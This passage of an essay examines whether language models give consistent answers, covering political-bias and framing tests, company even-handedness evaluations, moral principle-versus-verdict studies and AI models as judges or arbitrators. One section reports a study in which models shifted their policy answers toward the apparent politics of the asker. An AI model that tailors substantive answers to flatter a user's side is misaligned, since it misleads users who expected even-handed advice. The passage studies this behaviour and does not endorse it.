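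Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. Across the five multiple-choice questions, agreement rose with size in the DeepSeek family, but in Gemma 3 it fell from 64.2% at 4 billion parameters to 49.9% at 12 billion. Much of the disagreement in Gemma 3 12B was between a definite stance and a neutral one. Training it as a chatbot raised its share of neutral answers from 3.1% to 22.1% and lowered overall agreement, but barely changed agreement when neutral and uncertain answers were excluded. All the models in the size comparison were small, so the results may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

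### Policy recommendations

An ideology score averages a model's answers to many questions, so a model could have a stable score and still change its advice on a single decision when someone describes the same option differently.

Researchers still test framing effects with choices like Tversky and Kahneman's, worded as lives saved or lives lost. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models could read up to four of seven information cards before choosing. The models chose the safe option more often when the scenario described lives saved than when it described lives lost. Access to the cards reduced this gap in most models but rarely removed it. The gap was clearly within 10 percentage points in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and card limit, and two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points. Other models may be less susceptible,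 since Ge and colleagues (2026) found reasoning models largely insensitive to such wording.

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compared the high-stakes advice seven models gave when risks were described as gains or as losses. The recommendation changed in 32.41% of 6,644 groups of matched prompts, but 98.1% of those changes were to or from "uncertain" rather than between "yes" and "no". In about nine-tenths of the changes, loss wording made the model less favorable, turning "uncertain" into "no" or "yes" into "uncertain". The effect was well above the disagreement between repeated runs.

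The problem also had a fairly simple remedy. When the researchers converted the probabilities to a standard form, the rate of changed recommendations fell from 34.20% to 6.68% in a comparison with repeated runs. An adviser could do the same by stating both how many people would benefit from a policy and how many would not before asking about it.

Adding a party's name to a policy can also change how people rate it. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) cites similar findings for models, including one that a party cue changes how positive or negative they judge a statement to be. A tester can check for this by replacing real parties with labels such as "Party A", as *Polistemics* (2026) does. But a party's name can also be evidence, because knowing who wrote a vague proposal helps a reader predict how they would carry it out.

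A policy adviser should also apply the same standards to different clients. The closest published test appears to be *Poli-Bias* (2026), which compares how models analyze legally equivalent scenarios involving different countries. Two Qwen3.5 models showed the largest differences, rejecting the scenario's premise for one country but not the other in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. Such a rejection could be justified if the premise was plausible for only one country, but it would still leave one client without an analysis.

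Recommendations can also be too stable. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers had GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divide social budgets for Spain and Germany. The models' choices were highly consistent but responded only weakly to the differences between the two countries. The models would have passed an invariance test despite this failure of sensitivity.

### The companies' own tests of even-handedness

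In July 2025, a US executive order sought to keep "woke" AI systems out of government, though Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that it was unclear how companies could comply. That autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias. Both tests use written answers rather than a questionnaire, and each company grades the answers with one of its own models.

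OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics. The five prompts on each topic range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The grader checks responses for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal prompts affected objectivity more than charged conservative ones.

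This is only partly a consistency test. It asks five different questions on each topic, and the grader marks each answer against OpenAI's standard of objectivity rather than comparing it with the other four. A model that gave the same one-sided reply to all five would be consistent but score badly.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares a model's answers to 1,350 pairs of prompts that make the same kind of request from opposing sides, such as an essay arguing for each party's healthcare policy. An even-handed model answers both prompts with the same depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

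| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The Claude models ran with Anthropic's system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one, so the comparison wasn't entirely equal. The choice of grader mattered less for most models. As graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual judgments, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar exercise. Their largest disagreement was over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

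Anthropic repeated the test in 2026 for Claude Mythos 5.1. Without a system prompt, the model scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and its refusal rate fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can check such results. But both companies wrote their own definitions of bias and tested their own products, and they have a commercial interest in good scores.

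Matched requests are also a fair test only if the two sides deserve matching answers. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a test that has models praise and criticize paired subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, and compares the tone and helpfulness of the results. This could reveal a model that flatters only one side's presidents, but two presidents' records are never equivalent. If the evidence on an empirical question strongly favors one side, a model would have to misrepresent some of it to present equally strong evidence for both.

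### When adapting to the user is a service

OpenAI's standard allows a model to mirror the user's tone, but not to change its reasoning, coverage or facts. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* similarly allows personalization settings to affect how ChatGPT communicates facts, but not the facts themselves.

Models' answers to political questions can depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested models on the same American survey questions while changing what they were told about the asker. As the asker's apparent politics moved from left to right, the share of answers closer to Democrats' views than to Republicans' fell steadily or almost steadily in every model. Models gave much the same answers to a researcher from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, as to an academic with no stated politics.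 They gave noticeably more Republican answers to a researcher from the conservative Heritage Foundation than to someone who gave no identity.

The title suggests that models treat an anonymous tester as left of center and answer accordingly. Another possible explanation is that their answers already leaned Democratic and had less room to move further that way. In either case, a bias score describes the model's answers to a particular kind of questioner.

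Whether this is a fault depends on what the user wants. Someone who asks which party best fits their views should get an answer that depends on those views. A consistent model gives the same advice to people with the same views, whatever their race or age. Someone who asks for a speech in favor of gun control wants a one-sided text, so a fair test compares its quality with that of a speech against gun control.

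The shift is harder to defend when the user asks what the government should do, as in the survey questions that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used. A liberal and a conservative who compared answers could find that the model had given each of them an answer that supported their own side. They had not asked for advice tailored to their politics, and could not have noticed the tailoring from a single conversation.

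A model can apparently adapt its tone without changing its verdict. Isley and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 revise only the tone of answers it had already written, and its verdicts stayed the same.

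## Stated principles and verdicts on particular cases

A tester can also check a model's verdicts against its stated principles. The tester first asks about the principles, then describes cases they cover and asks for a verdict on each. The answers are inconsistent if a principle rules out a verdict.

Suppose a model says that people should never lie. The tester then describes a woman with late-stage dementia who wakes every morning and asks where her husband is. He died five years ago. Her son tells her that he is at the grocery store, and the model approves. Three statements now seem to conflict:

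1. Every lie is wrong.
2. What the son told his mother was a lie.
3. What the son told his mother was not wrong.

A model that accepts all three of these contradicts itself, though any two can be true together. It can give up the first by adding an exception or by ranking another principle above honesty, or it can give up the second by reading the case differently.

| Way out | What the model might say | What a further question should show |
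|---|---|---|
| Exception | Never lie, except to people who can't retain the truth | It disapproves if the mother has a good memory, even if the truth would hurt her just as much |
| Ranking | Lying is wrong, but causing this much suffering is worse | It approves in that case too |
| Different reading | Joining in her version of events isn't lying | It says in a separate conversation that the son didn't lie |
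| Contradiction | Nothing that fits both answers | Its answers follow none of these patterns |

The original mismatch can't tell the tester which row applies, so the further questions are essential. Most published studies don't ask them.

### Moral hypocrisy and missing principles

An early study, *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024), gave two questionnaires to GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both long since replaced. One asks how much concerns such as fairness or loyalty matter in general, and the other asks how wrong particular acts are. Compared with people, both models were reasonably consistent within each questionnaire. But the values they endorsed in general conflicted with their ratings of particular acts, which the study called hypocrisy.

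Correlation can measure agreement between two questionnaires only if the answers to each vary. If a model always gives fairness the top score and always condemns unfair acts, its principles and verdicts agree perfectly, but a correlation can't show this because neither answer changes.

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compares models' answers to 23 general questions with their choices in specific scenarios. If a model endorses a principle in a share p of paraphrases and follows it in a share c of scenarios, its deviation is |c − p|. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers recommend starting a new chat for each question, because a model that can see its earlier answer often adjusts its later answers to match.

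Some of the deviations arise because the stated principle doesn't cover the case. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then said that a self-driving car should swerve into one person, but not two, to save five. Gu and colleagues count the refusal to swerve into two people as a deviation because they take the stated principle to express utilitarianism. But the model had agreed only to trade one life for five, which is consistent with refusing to trade two for five.

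In another example, GPT-4.1 agreed that pay should depend on contribution. When asked why a colleague who contributed less was demanding an equal bonus, it chose greed as the explanation. When the question put the model in the colleague's place, it chose the difficulty of measuring performance. This looks like a double standard about motives, but neither answer is about how anyone should be paid.

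A mismatch can also disappear once the tester asks about another principle. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models about two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has a history of heavy drinking, drug use, smoking or poor diet. Models and people rated that patient's responsibility for the behavior almost the same on a five-point scale (4.43 and 4.42). Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models tended to choose at random.

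Someone can consistently blame a patient for drinking and still think that hospitals shouldn't ration care by blame. The models' answers fit this position. Hosseini and colleagues also asked whether it was fair to allocate the kidney on the basis of behavior, and the models answered that it was not. A tester who assumed that responsibility should affect treatment would call the models inconsistent. When the researchers turned reasoning on, most model families assigned the patient more responsibility, but their allocations moved no closer to the human pattern. This supports the researchers' view that the models hold a stable principle, although each model answered as a simulated study participant.

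### Moral answers turned into logic

In *Incoherent by Design?*, published in August 2026, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum tried to detect contradictions with formal logic. They covered three schools of ethics: utilitarianism, deontology (which judges acts by rules and duties) and virtue ethics (which judges acts by the character they express).

The researchers wrote four scenarios, which concerned lying to the mother with dementia, dividing a library budget between busy and small branches, choosing between hospital care for 10 dying children and screening that would save 50 adults a year, and dismissing a remorseful employee. They wrote three prompts for each combination of scenario and school, 36 in all. They ran each prompt on three small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

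Gemini-based software and human annotators then translated the answers into modal logic, which adds symbols for "necessarily" and "possibly" to ordinary logic. In deontic logic, a related branch, O(A) means that A is obligatory and P(A) means that A is permissible. If A and B can't both be done, O(A) implies that B is not permissible, so O(A) and P(B) contradict each other. The researchers compared each model's three answers to each set of prompts in pairs. The table shows how many of the nine pairs, three from each model, they judged to conflict.

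| Scenario | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to the mother | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Library budget | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hospital program | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dismissal | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total, out of 36 pairs | 9 | 7 | 3 |

The study's headline contradiction rate of up to 78% comes from the first row, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. Over the whole study, 19 of 108 pairs (about 18%) conflicted. Llama accounted for 10 of the 19, GPT-OSS for 5 and Mistral for 4.

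The prompts explain some of the conflicts. The first deontological prompt about the mother describes the child's lie as violating a universal duty to tell the truth. The second describes telling the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Both end with "Is this morally correct?", but "this" refers to lying in the first and to telling the truth in the second. They also emphasize different duties, and deontologists disagree about what to do when duties conflict. The prompts never named a school of ethics or instructed the model to follow one, so a model that weighed consequences had not broken any instruction.

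Translating the answers into logic creates other conflicts. In the library scenario, Llama described funding the smaller branches as "morally justifiable" and later as "morally correct", which the translation made an obligation, O(A). In another answer, Llama wrote that favoring the busy branches could be considered justifiable from a utilitarian perspective, which became a permission, roughly P(B). The two formulas contradict each other, but the original answers don't clearly conflict, because two policies can both be justifiable.

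The example about the mother is weaker still. One of Llama's answers was that whether the choice was right depended on motivations and consequences. Another was that it depended on weighing honesty against the need to protect her and on considering long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues note that these conditions aren't identical and treat the pair as inconsistent. But two answers contradict each other only if one denies what the other asserts, and neither of these gave a verdict.

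The experiment also appears to have used one answer per prompt and model, with no measure of how often the translated answers would conflict if a model received the same prompt twice. The researchers acknowledge that they used few scenarios, the wording may have introduced unintended cues, and translation into logic can lose nuance. The 78% therefore doesn't show how often even these three models contradict themselves. The method could still be useful for answers that state firm rules, if someone checks each conflict against the original text.

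### Justifications that seem not to fit the choice

A model may also state a principle in the same answer as its verdict. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, collected more than 600 such answers from 13 models on six dilemmas. AI judges sorted the answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People reason from punishment and self-interest at the first two stages, from social expectations and rules at the middle two, and from abstract principles such as human rights at the last two.

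The judges placed 86% of the answers in stages 5 and 6, the top two, whereas about half of people are at stage 4. Most models' justifications broadly matched their choices, but some models gave justifications from stages 5 and 6 for choices that seemed to belong to stages 3 and 4. Kasat and colleagues call this gap "moral decoupling". It was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking.

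Kohlberg's theory assigns stages to justifications, not to actions. In one of the six dilemmas, Heinz steals a drug he can't afford in order to save his wife. A person at any stage can support or oppose the theft. Someone at the highest stage might support it because a life matters more than property, or oppose it because other patients need the drug just as much. A high-stage justification for leaving the drug alone is therefore not a logical inconsistency.

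Checking whether the stated principle supports the chosen action would be more informative. If a model's answer states that life always outweighs property but advises Heinz not to steal, the advice appears to contradict the principle. As a step toward this check, Kasat and colleagues suggest dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding principle supports the wrong action. Designing them would require agreement on which action is right.

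### Reasons given before and after the decision

The principles a model cites also depend on when the tester asks for them. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave a wide range of models 640 versions of the trolley problem. In each, a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. The models either reasoned before deciding or explained their decision afterwards.

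Another model sorted the reasons into 16 types, eight consequentialist (based on outcomes, such as saving the most lives) and eight deontological (such as treating everyone equally). The score is the consequentialist share minus the deontological share. It averaged 0.052 for reasoning before the decision and 0.230 for explanations afterward, which correspond to consequentialist shares of about 53% and 62%.

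Samway and colleagues conclude that reasoning before a decision tends to favor deontological principles, but this is true only in comparison with the explanations given afterward. On average, the reasoning before the decision was still slightly consequentialist. It leaned deontological when the groups differed in gender (−0.143) but was clearly consequentialist when they differed in age (0.364).

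The decisions also differed depending on whether models reasoned or decided first. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, models scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first. Models that decided first saved fewer people but gave more consequentialist reasons. This is possible because the types of consequentialist reason include saving the person who will contribute most to society, which could favor one doctor over five criminals.

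Because the decisions differed, the change in reasons doesn't prove that the later explanations were false. But a tester who takes a model's principles from its explanations could find a conflict in one format and none in the other. The reasons given first were more closely related to whether models saved the larger group, which is some evidence that they better reflect how a model decides.

### Revising the principle instead of the verdict

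Even a real contradiction between a model's stated principle and its verdict doesn't show which of the two is wrong. If the principle is "never lie" and the verdict is that the son's lie was acceptable, the model's critics may call the verdict a mistake, but many people would keep the verdict and conclude that the principle was too simple.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls described a method for settling such conflicts. A person starts with judgments about particular cases, looks for principles that would explain them, and revises whichever seems less convincing when the two disagree. The person repeats this until judgments and principles agree, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Even firm convictions, such as the belief that religious intolerance is wrong, are only "provisional fixed points". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective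 Equilibrium* calls the method the dominant one in moral and political philosophy.

Rawls distinguished a narrow version of reflective equilibrium, which looks for principles that fit a person's initial judgments with only minor changes, from a wide version, which also considers rival principles and the arguments for them. In the wide version, a person may give up a firm judgment because a principle is convincing enough, which philosophers call "biting the bullet". For example, a strict opponent of lying might decide that a lie they first judged acceptable was wrong after all.

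Some judgments should count more than others. Rawls relied on considered judgments, which people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. He allowed people to discard judgments they made with hesitation. By analogy, if a model approves the son's lie in 11 of 20 runs, that verdict is a poor reason to revise a principle the model states every time. If it approves the lie in all 20 runs, under several wordings, the principle is more likely to need revision.

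*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) applies this method to the written principles, often called a constitution, that some companies use to train their models. On this view, judgments about cases can be reasons to change the constitution as well as to correct the model. A company that treats its constitution as fixed would always correct the verdict, even when the principle was badly written.

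### What a fair test would let the model do

A fair test would let a model state exceptions and priorities when it gives a principle. A yes-or-no question such as "Is lying always wrong?" can force a model to accept a cruder rule than the one it applies. The tester should also ask whether the model thinks the principle covers the case, separately from asking for its verdict. Each question should be asked in its own conversation to keep the first answers independent, and asked several times to measure noise.

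If a conflict remains, the tester can show the model both answers and let it revise either one. These revisions need a limit, because a model that can add an exception after every conflict will never fail the test. An exception for "this mother on this morning" doesn't explain why the case is different. Universalizability requires an exception to name a general feature, such as the listener's inability to retain the truth.

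The tester can then try the revised principle on new cases. A model normally starts each conversation with no memory of the last one, so the revision is lost unless the tester includes it in the prompt. The tester can include the revised principle to test whether the model can apply it, or leave it out to test whether the principle describes how the model already judges.

A test should also let a model answer that it has no general principle, but the tester should report how often it does. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions in *Alignment Revisited*, and Gu and colleagues left the model out of their comparison. Counting those answers as consistent would have rewarded the model for avoiding the questions.

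Suppose the model revises "never lie" to allow lies that comfort people who can't retain the truth. The tester writes 20 new cases, half of which fall under the exception, and presents them without mentioning the revised rule. If the rule predicts 19 of the 20 verdicts, the original conflict probably came from an exception the model had not stated. If it predicts only 11, about as many as a coin toss would, the rule is a poor description of how the model judges lies.

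## Treating like cases alike as a standard for AI judges

If two burglars commit the same crime and one gets twice the other's sentence, at least one sentence may be wrong. Many lawyers think the difference is also unfair in itself, even if the law allowed both sentences. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British philosopher H. L. A. Hart made treating like cases alike, and different cases differently, a central part of justice. He thought officials could apply even a bad law justly, in the limited sense of applying it to everyone it covered, without prejudice or favor.

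Suppose two tenants in neighboring buildings withhold their rent because the heating is broken. One judge evicts the first, and another lets the second stay. The evicted tenant can complain that nothing about the two cases explains the difference, so the courts haven't shown the two tenants equal respect. Other tenants can't predict whether they may withhold rent. The landlord who lost is worse off than a competitor in the same position. And if judges may decide such cases either way, they can favor friends or punish critics, and nobody can prove it.

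Most of this applies equally to an AI judge, but the last point changes. The people who train the model, write its instructions or decide when to replace it might have friends to favor, even though the model itself does not. Uniform verdicts restrain their power only if nobody can adjust the model for a particular case.

### Noise in human judgment

In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation in judgments that should be the same. They describe a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges read the same 16 invented cases. The average sentence was 7 years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by an average of 3.8 years over the same defendant. At an insurance company, two underwriters pricing the same risk typically differed by 55%, while executives had expected about 10%.

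The judges' sentences for a given case had a standard deviation of about 3.4 years. Part of this came from some judges being harsher than others across all cases (2.4 years), and part from judges disagreeing about which cases deserved harsher sentences (also 2.4 years). The squares of the two parts add up to roughly the square of the total (2.4² + 2.4² ≈ 3.4²).

If one model decided every case, the differences between judges would disappear, but the model could still decide the same case differently from one run to the next, as GPT-4o did on hard appeals.

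Removing noise also leaves bias untouched. For a set of numerical judgments, Kahneman and colleagues write

mean squared error = bias² + noise²,

where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose the right sentence is 5 years. Human judges average 6 years with a standard deviation of 3, so their error is 1² + 3² = 10. A model that always gives 8 years has an error of 3² + 0² = 9. The formula rates the model as slightly more accurate, although it keeps every defendant in prison for three years too long.

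*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) measures accuracy by distance from the average of the judges' sentences. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did, so the study suggests that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges. That follows only if the average is about right. A model that always gave the average sentence would score perfectly even if the judges as a group were much too harsh.

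### Is the principle empty, or even wrong?

Peter Westen argued in "The Empty Idea of Equality" (1982) that "treat like cases alike" adds nothing to the law. No two cases are alike in every way, so "alike" has to mean alike in the ways that matter, and some rule has to settle which ways those are. But anyone who has the rule can apply it to each case separately. Suppose the law lets tenants withhold rent when the heating fails, and two tenants face eviction for doing so. Both should stay because the rule protects each of them, and a judge doesn't need to compare their cases to see this.

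Westen's argument works best where the rule gives a single answer. If the law allows four to six years for a burglary, sentences of four and six years both follow the rule. The burglar who got six can still object if nothing about the two crimes explains the difference, and that objection depends on comparing the two sentences. So the principle of treating like cases alike adds the most where the law leaves a choice, which is also where testers have no single correct answer to check against.

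Another objection is that consistency can require a court to repeat its mistakes. David Strauss, in "Must Like Cases Be Treated Alike?" (2002), and Andrei Marmor, in "Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?" (2005), both doubt that equality is a good reason to repeat a mistake. If a court wrongly jails a man for a year and an identical case comes before it the next day, jailing the second defendant would wrong another person without helping the first.

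There can be reasons to follow an earlier decision even if it was wrong. People may have relied on it, as a company does when it signs a contract because a court has enforced the same clause before. Equality can also matter when people compete. If a tax office wrongly exempts one bakery, the bakery next door may lose customers, and exempting both would at least remove that disadvantage. Neither reason gives a court grounds to jail the second man. If a court discovers that a model has been making a mistake, it has a better reason to reopen the old cases than to repeat the mistake in new ones.

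### A war crimes appeal with two defendants

Two experiments by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago bear on whether consistency makes a good judge. Both repeated experiments that other researchers had designed for people. The first repeated one from Spamann and Klöhn's *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (2016), in which 32 US federal judges spent up to 55 minutes on an appeal adapted from a case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

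The defendant was the most senior general of a country bordering Bosnia. He had supplied an armed group there, knowing that it was committing atrocities, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting war crimes. The appeal depended on whether the law required the help to be "specifically directed" at the crimes. Both sides agreed that his help was not, so if the law required this, he had to go free.

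The study varied both the defendant and the precedent. The defendant was either Borislav Vuković, a Serb nationalist who had told the trial court that his "only regret about the war is that too few of Serbia's enemies died", or Ante Horvat, a Croat who expressed deep regret and later worked for a reconciliation commission. The precedent was either a decision that had rejected the requirement after a long discussion, which favored conviction, or one that had mentioned it in passing while defining a different form of liability, which favored acquittal.

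The study's *Online Appendix* lists every judge's decision. The table shows how many upheld the conviction.

| Defendant | Precedent for conviction | Precedent for acquittal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | 7 of 7 | 6 of 8 | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Horvat (sympathetic) | 4 of 11 | 3 of 6 | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Total | 11 of 18 (61%) | 9 of 14 (64%) | 20 of 32 (63%) |

The defendant's character made a difference of about 45 percentage points, and the precedent made almost none. The judges' written reasons were mostly about the law. No judge gave the defendant's character as a ground for the decision, though one who upheld Horvat's conviction dismissed "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over".

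With so few judges, the 45-point gap is uncertain, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 75 points. Three judges who voted to reverse gave reasons for upholding the conviction, so they had probably entered the wrong decision. Correcting their votes reduces the gap to 40 points. The two versions also differed in details other than likability, including the defendant's nationality and the towns where the crimes took place, and judges may have reacted to those.

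*Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to 299 judges in seven countries, including 29 of the Americans, and found a much smaller gap between the defendants. The gap was 9 points, which narrowly missed significance at the 5% level (p = 0.06). If the gap among those 29 Americans was still about 45 points, they contributed roughly 4 of the 9. The precedents made a difference of 5 or 6 points, which was further from significance.

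### What GPT-4o did with the same appeal

In *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran 2025), GPT-4o decided the same appeal. The precedent strongly affected its decisions, but the defendant's character did not. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn 2024) had compared 91 American law students with 31 of the judges. The students showed the same pattern as GPT-4o, while the judges showed the opposite.

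The experiment combined an invariance test with a sensitivity test. GPT-4o ignored the irrelevant change and responded to the relevant one, while the judges as a group did the reverse. But the sensitivity test is less clear-cut, because a court may legitimately disregard a remark that an earlier court made in passing. Of the 14 judges who had the precedent for acquittal, nine discussed it in their reasons, and seven of those nine declined to follow it, several because it was only such a remark. A model that always follows the nearest precedent may give some precedents too much weight.

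Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it outright to consider sympathy. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which Claude drafted and they lightly edited, the model sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The summary suggests that this formalism is "deeply embedded" in the model's architecture, but the evidence shows only that several prompts failed on one model. Further training might have succeeded, and other models have responded to sympathy in other cases, such as Liu's scenarios about victims.

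### A car accident and two ways of choosing the law

The second experiment concerned which state's law should govern a car accident. Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, had told 61 federal judges that they sat in either Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has an open-ended standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other, so the rule and the standard tended to give different answers. The researchers also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

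Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. In a summary posted by Lutzi (2023), they add that the judges showed some bias toward plaintiffs in both states. Judges who were supposed to apply South Dakota's standard often decided as if applying Wyoming's rule.

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave this case to GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Both models reached the legally expected answer every time, under both the rule and the standard. Posner and Saran count every departure from that answer as an error, but they acknowledge that a judge who departs from it under an open-ended standard may be using discretion that the standard allows. Departures from Wyoming's rule are harder to justify as discretion.

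A perfect score on this case doesn't show that GPT-5 would be as reliable on others. The experiment used variations of a single dispute. Earlier versions of the human study had also been online since 2019, so the model's training data may have included the problem and its solution. The slightly newer GPT-5.2 was much less consistent in Chen and colleagues' tests of Chinese criminal law.

### The rule of law, or a lack of mercy

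*Heart Versus Head* (2015) points out that judicial oaths require judges to put aside their feelings about the people before them, and on one reading GPT-4o did this. Horvat's regret came after the crimes and has no bearing on whether he aided them. If a judge acquits Horvat and convicts Vuković on the same evidence, the judge is convicting Vuković for being unpleasant.

Posner and Saran lean toward the other reading. In a passage that Norton and Rapoport quote, they argue that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad result. They also reason that a model that decides like a student must be a worse judge than professionals, unless students are better judges than professionals.

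The argument from students is weak. Experienced judges may be better than students at running a trial or assessing a witness and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's personality. The experiment measured only two things, and it can't show which of the judges' habits come from wisdom.

The argument about bad results is stronger. It goes back to Aristotle, who thought equity should correct the law where its general words don't fit an unusual case. For example, a park that bans vehicles should still admit an ambulance. But someone who makes that exception has found a relevant difference between an ambulance and a delivery van, so they are still treating like cases alike. A judge who acquits Horvat would need to explain what Horvat's regret has to do with the meaning of aiding and abetting.

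Mercy also has a recognized place in criminal law. Spamann and colleagues note that a defendant's attitude can't affect guilt in the case they used, though it may affect the sentence. In their larger experiment, judges also chose a sentence, and the instructions gave an example of 10, 25 or 40 years. Judges who saw a higher number tended to give longer sentences. That effect isn't mercy, so anyone who defends judges' departures from the law has to explain which of them are wise.

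Cynthia Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge, tells Rapoport that bankruptcy judges have some power to "do equity", but that if the law and the evidence require a result she dislikes, she will "hold my nose and do it". She may then explain her disagreement in a footnote or urge the higher court to reconsider.

Neither of Posner and Saran's experiments tests whether a model can use such a power well. A better test would ask the model for a sentence as well as a verdict. A remorseful defendant should get the same verdict as a defiant one but, where the law allows it, a somewhat shorter sentence. Another version could include an exception that the lawmakers had plainly overlooked, like the ambulance. A model that ignored both the remorse and the exception would be too rigid, and its lack of response to Horvat's regret would look less like impartiality.

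### One model deciding thousands of cases

Suppose a new law contains a confusing clause, and 1,000 judges each decide one case under it, with an independent 10% chance of misreading the clause. About 100 judges will get it wrong, and almost certainly between 70 and 130. If one model with the same 10% chance decides all the cases, it has a 90% chance of getting every case right and a 10% chance of getting every case wrong. The expected number of wrong decisions is the same, but a very bad outcome is far more likely. Real judges influence one another and real models vary between runs, so the contrast is less extreme in practice.

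Uniform errors are also harder to notice. When judges disagree about a clause, the losing side can point to a conflicting decision and appeal, and the US Supreme Court often takes cases for that reason. If every decision contains the same error, no decisions conflict, so somebody has to check them against the statute or another model. Once they find the error, however, correcting it is faster than correcting 100 judges. A single correction can fix all future cases, and the court can run the old ones again.

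Even when no answer is wrong, uniformity can favor one side. If landlords and tenants have equally good arguments in a dispute, different judges will decide it differently, so each side will sometimes win. A model with a slight lean toward landlords could decide for them every time. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said of close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

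Rizner argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that a court or firm that selects a model for contract disputes is choosing, at scale, among competing philosophies of contract. Like Arbel and Hoffman, he suggests that the parties name the model in advance. That would make the result more predictable for them, but other parties with the same dispute might name a different model and get a different result.

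### Where AI already decides disputes

Courts mostly use AI for work other than deciding cases. In a survey of US federal judges covered by Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*, fewer than 5% used it to inform or make decisions, and more used it for legal research. However, *AI Jurisprudence* (Datzov, 2024) describes the first automated adjudicators in courts around the world.

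Private arbitration has moved faster, since parties can agree to almost any procedure. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that administers private disputes, launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that need no hearing. The system analyzes the documents and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing the decision. The reviewer can catch mistakes but may also bring back some of the variation between judges. If reviewers approve almost every draft, the model is in practice deciding the cases.

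A private service called Arbitrus leaves more to AI. Its creators, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), say in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* that it performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. They are selling the product, so this is weak evidence of its quality.

Arbitration also makes uniform errors harder to find and correct. Awards are usually private, and American courts rarely overturn them for errors of law. If a model made the same mistake in hundreds of awards, the losing parties might never learn about one another.

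## What passing or failing a consistency test shows

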